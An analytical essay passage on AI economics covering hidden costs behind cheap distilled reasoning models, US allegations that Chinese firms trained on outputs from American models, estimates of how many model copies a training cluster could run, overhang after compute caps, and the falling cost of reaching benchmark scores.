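Two reasoning models from early 2025 became known for reported training costs that left out other costs. In January, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1, which it said had cost less than $450 to train. A few weeks later, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere presented s1, and press reports put its cost at under $50. Both figures were plausible for the final training run, which took 19 hours on eight H100s for Sky-T1 and 26 minutes on sixteen for s1.

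Both runs started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a finished model from Alibaba. Alibaba reported pretraining the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, so this one took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly $7 million at the rental price used for Apertus. Sky-T1 learned to reason from about 17,000 worked solutions, most of them written by another Alibaba model, and s1 from 1,000 written by Google's Gemini. The s1 team had collected Gemini's solutions to about 59,000 questions and kept the best, so even running the teacher cost far more than the size of the final dataset suggests.

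The same omission is still common. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) concludes that creating a distilled 8-billion-parameter model takes over 2,000 times less compute than training its ordinary counterpart. Its example is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on R1's solutions. The paper estimates that the distillation took 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and that pretraining Qwen3-8B took 1.7 × 10²⁴. But the distilled model started from Qwen3-8B's pretrained weights, so it needed that pretraining too.

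Wani and colleagues also made an error in the other direction by assuming that R1 uses all of its 685 billion parameters for every token, when it uses only 37 billion. Correcting this lowers the estimate for the distillation to about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 24,000 times less than pretraining Qwen3-8B. That is a fair estimate of the extra compute needed by someone who already has R1 and Qwen3-8B. Producing the student from scratch would also require pretraining Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's V3, on which R1 is built. Together they took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as the ordinary model, which supposedly takes more compute than the distilled one.

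## Training on a rival's outputs: the dispute over Chinese models

A company behind the frontier can learn a great deal by training on the outputs of its strongest competitor's model, a practice called distillation, without paying to develop that model. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale": DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from the models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". If they are right, the published costs of some Chinese models leave out work that American developers paid for.

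### The accusation and the replies

The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to its scale and to the breach of the American companies' terms. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China.

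The agencies single out DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 as misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data. The models' release dates weaken this example. The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train V3 and R1, but at most three of them (GPT-4, GPT-4o and a "mini" version) existed when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The others, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out in 2025. They may have helped DeepSeek update its models later that year, but they cannot have made V3's original training run cheaper.

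None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and a spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. A year earlier, DeepSeek had told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained some AI-generated answers.

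Chinese officials have defended distillation more openly. Reuters reports that at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, they told American officials it was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. After the advisory, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China had threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

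### The price of 151 million exchanges

Anthropic has published counts of exchanges, where an exchange is one request to Claude and its answer. The first three rows below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and the others from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | up to February 2026 | over 150,000 |
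| Moonshot | up to February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | up to February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports American limits on selling chips to China, so it is not a neutral source. Its figures also cover only what it detected. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported an earlier figure of 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one covered by the later count, so the two figures shouldn't be added.

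Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers to the customers as their own models' output, and trained on such exchanges. If so, the cost of those answers is a joint cost of serving customers and developing the next model.

Pricing the exchanges requires guessing how long they were. The table below prices Alibaba's 151 million exchanges at the list price of Claude Opus 4.6, which is $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 was one of the two models Alibaba targeted. The last column compares the number of output tokens with the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's training set, as reported by Alibaba.

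| Assumed tokens per exchange | Total output | Cost at list price | Share of 36 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 in, 1,000 out | 0.15 trillion | $4 million | 0.4% |
| 2,000 in, 4,000 out | 0.6 trillion | $17 million | 1.7% |
| 30,000 in, 10,000 out | 1.5 trillion | $60 million | 4.2% |

The middle row suits ordinary questions with some written reasoning. The last row is more realistic for long programming tasks, where the model rereads a lot of code at every step, although developers usually get a discount for text the model has already processed. Alibaba probably paid less than list price, since the NSA, CISA and FBI report that the companies saved money by buying in bulk.

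These outputs would add very little to a pretraining set, but they are a huge collection for post-training. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, and Alibaba could have discarded 99% of its exchanges and still had almost twice that number.

Buying the outputs costs far more than training on them. If the student model uses 17 billion parameters per token, like the Qwen model that Thomson Reuters started from, one pass over 0.6 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. At the rental price used for Apertus, that pass would cost about $130,000, less than a hundredth of the $17 million spent on the outputs. But a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction for companies short of computing power was that they could reuse the answer to one expensive query.

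At the middle row's 11 cents an exchange, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 50 million exchanges to double V3's published cost of $5.6 million. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek by February 2026 would have cost $16,500. DeepSeek may have taken many more from OpenAI, but GPT-4o was cheaper than Opus. The published total does exclude any purchased data, as the agencies say, but the experiments and salaries it also excludes almost certainly cost more.

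### What outputs can replace

Worked answers are the most obvious thing to buy from a rival's model. Without them, a developer has to pay experts to write solutions, or have its own model make many attempts and keep the ones that succeed. Anthropic says that some companies also had Claude invent tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had it grade answers against a list of criteria, which otherwise requires human graders or a separate reward model.

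A rival's outputs can also replace some experiments. A team that has seen a good solution to a long programming task knows roughly what to train its model to do, so it needs fewer trial runs. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and study model architectures. This use is closer to hiring an engineer than to distillation, and a company could do it without training on Claude's answers.

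Training on a rival's outputs does not replace pretraining, because a few hundred billion tokens about programming and reasoning cannot supply the broad knowledge that a model gets from tens of trillions of tokens of text. It also doesn't change serving costs, which depend on the size of the student model and not on the source of its training data.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip export controls because large-scale extraction requires advanced chips. Reuters instead concludes that distillation could undercut the controls by letting Chinese developers draw on American capabilities. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Fortune* that the controls don't cover distillation itself.

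On the assumptions above, training on the outputs takes about 56,000 chip-hours, or a little over two days on a cluster of 1,000 chips. Export controls would hardly hinder that. But pretraining the same student model on 36 trillion tokens takes 60 times as many chip-hours, and reinforcement learning and serving customers also require chips, so the controls still limit most of what a follower has to do.

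The invented company from the first section spent $500 million on development, of which $60 million went to the final run, $240 million to experiments and $200 million to staff and data. If a follower paid for an identical final run and bought $17 million of outputs, its total saving would be the part of the other $440 million that it avoided, minus the $17 million.

| Share of experiments, staff and data avoided | Net saving | Share of development cost |
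|---|---|---|
| 10% | $27 million | 5% |
| 25% | $93 million | 19% |
| 50% | $203 million | 41% |

The true share is unknown. Half seems high to me as a general estimate only if the follower already has good engineers, because a teacher model's answers don't reveal how its developer built it. A follower also saves money by reading published research and downloading open weights, neither of which requires distillation. It still needs to own or rent the $1.5 billion cluster.

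### What students gain from a stronger teacher

Early experiments suggested that imitation was mostly superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had barely improved on tests of knowledge and programming that the training examples didn't cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style without its ability. Using a larger base model improved performance much more than adding examples.

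Since then, base models have become much stronger, and teacher models now produce long written reasoning that student models can learn to follow. DeepSeek tested this directly in its first R1 paper by training two copies of a 32-billion-parameter base model, one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and the other on R1's worked solutions.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Training on R1's solutions |
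|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (AIME) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 55.0% | 62.1% |

The student model gained 26 points in mathematics but only 7 in science, which also requires factual knowledge. This fits the older result better than it first appears to, because training on a good teacher's outputs can improve how a student uses the knowledge it already has, but a few hundred thousand examples cannot supply everything missing from its pretraining.

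A good part of the benefit comes from the reasoning. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports an experiment in which Anthropic trained student models on outputs from Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%. The 8.6-point difference is large, given that the lower score left 28.2 points to gain, but it measures the value of full reasoning over summaries, not the total gain from distillation.

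Anthropic also found that distillation could significantly improve a model's programming, reasoning and use of software tools with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. Some gains carried over to subjects the exchanges hardly mentioned. This transfer is harder to reconcile with the 2023 results, and it means that a count of examples on one subject may understate what a student model learns.

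### Why the gap is narrow

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between them and the best closed models is a reasonable measure of how far behind Chinese developers are. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the most capable open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models on its combined index of capabilities. The difference in score was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

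Other tests show a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Distillation could explain part of this difference if companies mostly collect outputs on the kinds of tasks that public benchmarks contain. But training on leaked or similar questions would produce the same pattern without distillation.

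An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike and a longtime critic of Chinese technology theft, also calls distillation only "part of the reason", as quoted by Just Security. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before imposing new restrictions.

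The companies' behaviour shows that they value the outputs highly. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax would be unlikely to do this if the data made no difference, which counts against the view that distillation is a minor matter.

The timing counts against the view that distillation is the main cause, because the gap was smallest before most of the known copying took place. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the low point came around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges up to February 2026 and more than 186 million in that summer's figures, yet the followers did not catch up. The leaders may also have been speeding up, so that the gap would have grown without distillation, or Anthropic may have become better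 at detecting it.

DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design and 8-bit arithmetic produced savings that no amount of text from GPT-4o could have. On present evidence, distillation seems important in explaining programming and reasoning ability, where answers transfer well, but less so in explaining general knowledge and low training costs.

New defences against distillation now allow a better test of whether it is the main cause of the narrow gap between Chinese and American models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, predicted in April that models built this way might not keep their abilities as detection improved.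 If distillation is the main cause, and other American developers adopt similar defences, Chinese models trained after October 2026 should fall noticeably further behind. Models released soon after the change will be weak evidence, because their developers could have collected the training data earlier.

### What copying costs the leader

Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that, according to Kratsios's memorandum, the copies do not match the full capabilities of American models, but their developers can sell them for less. A leader has to recover its development cost from customers, so a follower that avoided part of that cost can charge prices at which the leader would lose money.

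Suppose the invented company earns $60 million a month from its model, after the cost of serving it, until a cheaper model matches it. Earnings then fall to $20 million a month, and the company replaces the model a year after release. With a four-month lead, it earns $400 million over the year, $100 million less than it spent on development. With an eight-month lead, it earns $560 million. It breaks even with a lead of six and a half months, and a company that expected a shorter lead would have reason to spend less on the next model.

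In this example, each month of lead is worth $40 million. Selling Alibaba its 151 million exchanges for $17 million would therefore be a bad deal if they shortened the lead by even two weeks. 许 reports that Anthropic has turned such business away, giving up "meaningful revenue" by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At the average price in the middle estimate, that traffic would be worth about $18 million per trillion tokens.

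The example may exaggerate the damage, however, because it assumes that customers leave quickly once a cheaper model catches up. The period after R1 suggests that many don't. Anthropic put its annualised revenue at about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and over $5 billion by that August, and cheap Chinese models were closest to the frontier during those months. For a company that uses AI to write software, a model that fails slightly less often can be worth several times the price, and by the time a follower matches it, the leader usually has a better one. If Moonshot and DeepSeek did forward customers' requests to Claude, they apparently also thought a better model was worth paying more for.

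The market may also divide between open and closed models. Nathan Lambert predicts in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, while closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. He thinks the long-term contest depends more on economics than ability, because revenue pays for further investment. American developers also benefit from the cheap Chinese models. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) describes prominent American developers building products on top of Chinese open models.

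Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had trained a Qwen model on about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs, Reuters reports. A company that only distils has to wait for each new teacher model, so it stays some months behind however cheaply it can copy.

The leaders' defences protect those months of lead, but no leader can protect them alone. According to 许, Anthropic argues that distillers will move to a less guarded model unless other developers take similar measures. A developer that keeps selling to distillers collects all of the revenue, while its competitors share the harm from a shorter lead.

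## Running many copies on the chips that trained a model

Hardware overhang means that enough chips to run many copies of a powerful system already exist when someone first builds it. The argument for it is largely that training takes far more computation than running one copy, so once training ends, the same cluster can run a great many copies at once.

### Three tokens for every training token

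The size of the effect follows from the two rules of thumb in the first section. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and the finished model needs about 2N FLOP for each token it writes. If the developer spends the same amount of compute again on running the model, it gets:

Tokens written = 6 × N × D ÷ (2 × N) = 3D

The number of parameters cancels out. A larger model costs more to run, but it also cost more to train, by the same factor.

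Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the first rule, training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same compute is enough for the finished model to generate 45 trillion tokens, which would take more than 140,000 years at a constant 10 tokens a second.

How many copies can work at the same time depends on how quickly the cluster gets through that budget:

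Copies at once = 3D ÷ (length of the training run in seconds × tokens per second for each copy)

A short training run on a large cluster therefore allows more copies than a long one on a small cluster, even if both produce the same model.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied this reasoning to GPT-4. According to *Counting AGIs*, a post that compares several such estimates, he assumed a 115-day training run and a model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Three times 10 trillion tokens over 115 days is about 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. He expected each later generation to have ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Training would then take 100 times the compute and running each copy would take 10 times as much, so the number of copies would grow tenfold, to 3 million for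 GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. OpenAI did not follow that pattern, since GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Other forecasters gave similar or higher numbers with less detail. Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that a developer could use its training hardware to run "millions of instances" of a future model at 10 to 100 times human speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, suggested perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, assuming better methods would keep the price per token roughly flat as models improved.

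### From 24,000 chips to 1.2 million copies

For Llama 3 70B, one can also count copies from the speed of the chips. Meta's training cluster had about 24,000 H100s. Suppose that one H100 writes 2,000 tokens a second in total when it serves many users together, and that each copy needs 40 tokens a second:

2,000 ÷ 40 × 24,000 = 1.2 million copies

Calculating from the token budget gives nearly the same answer. If each chip performed 340 trillion operations a second, as Meta's did when training Llama 3.1 405B, the whole cluster could have trained the 70B model in about nine days. Generating 45 trillion tokens in that time would require 58 million tokens a second, enough for 1.5 million copies. The assumption of 2,000 tokens a second per chip therefore implies that chips run the model about 80% as efficiently as they train it. That is optimistic for reasons related to memory.

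The number of copies depends directly on the assumed speed of 40 tokens a second. That is about 30 words a second, much faster than anyone writes. At Davidson's 10 tokens a second, the same cluster would run 4.8 million copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, uses a higher speed. It describes a leading company running about 1 million copies at the end of 2027, each at 500 words a second, on 6% of its compute. The forecast treats that speed as 50 times human thinking, so it could equally have described 50 million copies at human speed. Total tokens per second is a more robust figure, and the number of copies is a way to picture it.

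### Memory and long contexts

A model can read its whole input in parallel, but it has to write one token at a time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes the consequences. For every new token, the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory, along with the KV cache, the numbers stored for each earlier token. Fetching the weights once can serve hundreds of copies, which is why providers process many users together, but each copy has its own cache. As a rule, the speed of arithmetic limits how fast the model reads, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data, limits how fast it writes.

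Memory capacity alone is a serious problem for the estimate of 1.2 million copies. Llama 3 70B needs about 0.33 megabytes of cache for each token of context. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, which leaves 500 for caches. The estimate puts 400 copies on each server, so each copy has room for about 3,800 tokens, or fewer than 3,000 words, which is enough to answer a question but not to work on a large program.

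If each copy has to hold 128,000 tokens, the most that the later Llama 3.1 can handle, only about 12 fit on a server and 36,000 on the cluster. Those copies would also be slow. To write one token per copy, the chips have to read nearly all 640 gigabytes of the server's memory, which takes 24 milliseconds at the H100's rated bandwidth and limits each copy to about 42 tokens a second. Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 benchmark runs of another model and found that the chips achieved about 30% of their rated bandwidth. At that rate, each copy of Llama would write about 13 tokens a second.

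Newer models need less memory for each token of context. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, but it uses the compressed cache that DeepSeek developed and stores only about a ninth as much per token as Llama. Even so, context length dominates Epoch AI's estimate of what the world's chips could do with it. The estimate covers all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 and takes 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users will accept. Dividing by that speed gives the largest number of copies:

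| Input for each 1,000 tokens written | Output tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The figure in the last row is probably too low for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. The calculation assumes that the model processes 128,000 tokens afresh for every 1,000 it writes, but an agent in the middle of a task has already processed most of its context and can reuse the cache. The cache has to be stored between steps, though, and SemiAnalysis reports that long agent sessions fill the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move caches to ordinary memory or disks and back.

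### Small models, long reasoning and busy chips

Llama 3 70B is also a favourable case because Meta trained it on 214 tokens per parameter, more than ten times the Chinchilla ratio. A developer that spent the same compute at 20 tokens per parameter would get a model with about 230 billion parameters, and the cluster could run only about 370,000 copies of it. Developers train small models on so many tokens to make them cheaper to serve, and a side effect is that the cluster can run more copies.

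Reasoning has the opposite effect. If a model writes nine tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, a copy running at 40 tokens a second produces an average of 4 answer tokens a second. The cluster still runs as many copies, but each takes ten times as long to finish a task as a model that answers directly. The reasoning tokens also fill the cache.

The chips that trained a model may not all be available to run it. Meta was still training Llama 3.1 405B when it released the 70B model, and the 405B run used enough chip-hours to occupy all 24,000 chips for 54 days. A company with customers also has to keep some chips serving them. *Counting AGIs* cites research by Epoch AI which found that developers do best to divide compute about equally between training and serving. With that split, a company that stopped all training could double the number of copies it runs, but it would have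 to give up work on the next model.

The table applies these changes one at a time to the original estimate.

| Assumption | Copies on 24,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens a second per chip, 40 per copy | 1.2 million |
| Same training compute, 20 tokens per parameter | 370,000 |
| 8,000 tokens of context for each copy | at most 570,000 |
| 128,000 tokens of context for each copy | at most 36,000 |
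| Half the chips stay with existing customers | 600,000 |

The overhang argument still holds for short tasks. For long tasks, the same cluster can run tens of thousands of copies rather than a million, which is still a large workforce to gain on the day training ends.

### Identical copies and specialists

A million copies of one model also share its weaknesses. Organisations benefit from people who know different things and make different mistakes, and a developer might do better with many specialised models than with one general one. For example, a model trained only on DNA sequences may predict DNA better than a model of the same size that also had to learn computer code. Specialised models are hard to merge once they have diverged, because training a model on one task tends to worsen its performance on others.

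The reply is that identical copies can share what they learn in a way people cannot. Large training runs already combine updates that thousands of chips compute from different data into one set of weights, even when some of the chips are using slightly outdated versions. A fleet of working copies could do something similar by sending hard cases to a central cluster, which would train the model on them and distribute the update to every copy. Specialized copies could also share updates with others in the same specialty.

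This is less of a dilemma than it sounds, because copies on the same server can share weights. If every copy had its own full set, an eight-chip server would fit only four copies of Llama 3 70B, and the cluster would run 12,000. But a company does not need a million specialties. Each of the cluster's 3,000 servers could hold a different specialist and run 400 copies of it, for the same total of 1.2 million. The main expense would be training the 3,000 specialists.

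A more damaging doubt applies to both kinds. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mostly add speed, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly as their number grows. He notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This is suggestive, but experiments also need chips, so a chip shortage could produce the same numbers even if the agents' ideas were good. The introduction to Naam's post mentions an apparent counterexample: many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Settling how much the swarm contributed would require a comparison with a single agent given as much time as it needed.

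### Counting agents on all the world's chips

A training cluster is only part of the hardware that someone could divert to a powerful system. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. AI Impacts' definition of hardware overhang also covers hardware outside the training cluster, though a developer may have trouble obtaining it. Competitors want to use their chips themselves, and a government worried about security might restrict the weights to a few guarded sites. But if the weights leaked, anyone with suitable chips could run them.

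In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run. An agent in their estimate is one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code. They convert projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips, into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips, then multiply that by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once. They start from memory because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make.

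With the most capable current models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so the range corresponds to about 33 million to 170 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper open-weight model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as an upper bound.

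The estimate thus varies by a factor of 11 to 57 depending on the choice of model, so any forecast for a system nobody has built is uncertain. If the first very powerful system needs as much memory as today's best models, tens of millions of copies could run by the end of 2027. If it needs a hundred times as much, fewer than 2 million could run.

The estimate is also an upper bound, because it includes chips as soon as manufacturers could produce them, although building data centres may delay their use, and assumes that every chip runs agents. If only a fifth of the hardware ran agents, the range for the most capable models would be about 7 million to 34 million. The estimate measures hours of work without accounting for quality.

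Capacity for this kind of work has been growing faster than computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index, described in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. New chips have improved a good deal in the respects that limit agents, so the world's chips could run about 77% more agents per unit of arithmetic than a year earlier. The formula based on FLOP would not capture any of this improvement.

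### What the second copy costs

When a company reuses its training cluster to run a model, the first copy is extremely expensive and later copies are very cheap. Training Llama 3 70B at 340 trillion operations a second per chip would take about 5.1 million chip-hours, or about $12 million at the March 2026 H100 rental price of $2.35 an hour. Buying 24,000 chips would cost about $1.5 billion at the price per chip assumed for DeepSeek's cluster. Each additional copy then costs only the chip time it uses.

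The value of that share depends on what else the chip could be used for. If the chip would otherwise sit idle, an extra copy costs little more than electricity, at most about 11 cents an hour for each H100. If a customer would have rented the chip, the copy costs the lost rent.

| Alternative use of the chip | Short tasks, 50 copies per chip | Long contexts, 1.5 copies per chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 cents an hour | 7 cents an hour |
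| Renting it out at $2.35 an hour | 4.7 cents an hour | $1.57 an hour |

One could also divide the cost of training equally among the copies. Each of 1.2 million copies would then be charged $10 of the $12 million. This rule has the same weakness as dividing a teacher's compute among its students, because the charge for each copy depends on how many others the company decides to run.

Epoch AI's estimates conflict on whether chips will be busy or idle. In May 2026, it estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, against 3.4-fold for the capacity to produce them, and concluded that a shortage was near. The tenfold figure rests on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, which includes input tokens and combines large and small models. In October, Li and Bye calculated that if just 20% of the new hardware served customers at current prices, it would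 bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenue, if it keeps growing fivefold a year, will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster or prices fall, many of those chips will be little used.

Chip rents rose in 2026, which suggests that chips were still scarce, so the second row of the table is the better guide for now. But scarcity would not prevent an overhang. A developer with a much more capable model would have good reason to move chips to it from less valuable work, and its customers would probably prefer the new model. The shortage would raise the price of each copy.

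### A jump in training after a pause

The other common meaning of overhang concerns the size of training runs. Opponents of legal limits on training compute argue that chips would keep accumulating under a limit, and that once it ended, developers would make up the lost progress in a single jump, leaving everyone less time to prepare.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* separates two conditions that this argument needs. First, the limit must end suddenly, or developers must find a way around it. Second, developers must then be able to catch up with where they would have been without the limit.

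Suppose a cap limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP for two years, and that without it the largest run would have grown 2.6-fold a year, as fast as the world's computing capacity. If developers can catch up fully, their first run after the cap ends uses 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as if there had been no cap. If growth only resumes at its old rate, they need another two years to reach that size and remain two years behind where they would have been. The difference also matters to a company considering a pause on its own, because it would permanently lose its lead only in the second case.

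AI Impacts thinks the truth lies between these two models and gives several reasons to doubt a full recovery. Developers learn from each run, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better for a team that completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, produce useful data and speed up research. A cap reduces all of these benefits, so developers have less money and experience when it ends than they would have had without it.

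Jeffrey Heninger's search for precedents, the AI Impacts study described in the first section, gives the doubters some support, because he should have found some clear examples if technologies usually leapt forward after an interruption. But a proper precedent would need an input that, like training compute, grew steadily until something outside the field stopped it. AI Impacts doubts that a very close precedent exists, so a search among other technologies provides little evidence about what happens after such an interruption.

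Heninger's closest case, the land speed record, is more worrying than the overall result because drivers used jet engines that others had paid to develop for aircraft. AI developers would be in a similar position under a cap on training, because customers would still pay to use existing models and companies would keep buying chips to serve them. When the cap ended, developers would have the hardware for a larger run but no experience of running one. A sudden jump in training compute therefore seems quite likely after a long cap, with a smaller jump in what the models can do. A policy that made chips scarcer or more expensive would not have this effect.

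The limit's effects depend heavily on how it ends. A government might repeal it after a rival country's breakthrough, a court might strike it down, or it might expire. AI Impacts recommends planning for the end from the start, for instance with a ceiling that rises gradually. When two years of progress are spread over two years, governments and companies have time to adapt to each new model, and safety researchers can study powerful systems before more powerful ones arrive. If the same progress comes all at once, they lose most of that time.

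A commenter on the AI Impacts post points out that a cap on training can also enlarge the first kind of overhang, because it doesn't limit the supply of chips for running models. If capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, 21 times as many copies of the largest permitted model could run after two years under the cap.

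## The falling price of a fixed level of performance

The cost of another copy depends on how much chip time it needs to do a given job, and developers keep finding ways to do the same job for less. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, track the "price of thought", the lowest cost of getting a given test score. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, 725 times less. Prices fell much more slowly on average across several tests, though still 13-fold each year.

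### How Epoch AI builds the series

The method fixes a score and then looks, at each date, for the cheapest model on sale that reaches it:

Price of a score = lowest value of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) per question

Epoch AI also varies how long each model reasons, because a strong model on a low setting can be cheaper than a weaker one on a high setting. The price drops in a step whenever a cheaper option reaches the score, and a line fitted to the logarithm of the price gives the average rate of decline. In *The plunging price of thought*, the full report behind the article, Roodman (2026) finds that the price has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023 on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, about 8% of the original price is left after a year, hence the 13-fold fall.

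The low figure in the science example, four hundredths of a cent, is for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Franzen reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026) that OpenAI charged $0.50 per million output tokens for the model's successor, half the old price or less. GPT-5.6 Luna therefore cost at least $1 per million output tokens, so four hundredths of a cent bought at most 400 output tokens.

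Roodman and Bye attribute the starting figure to o3 and give its release date as 31 January 2025, but the model OpenAI released that day was the smaller o3-mini. The table uses the launch price of each model.

| Starting model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens that 30 cents buys | Fall in price per token | Fall in tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | $4.40 | 68,000 | at most 4.4-fold | at least 170-fold |
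| o3 | $40 | 7,500 | at most 40-fold | at least 19-fold |

An answer of 68,000 tokens seems far too long for a multiple-choice question, so the 30-cent figure may be for o3, which came out in April. Either way, a large part of the fall came from shorter answers, which would not show up in a series of token prices.

### Why the rates differ so much

A 725-fold fall in 18 months is about 80-fold a year. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only 47-fold in that time.

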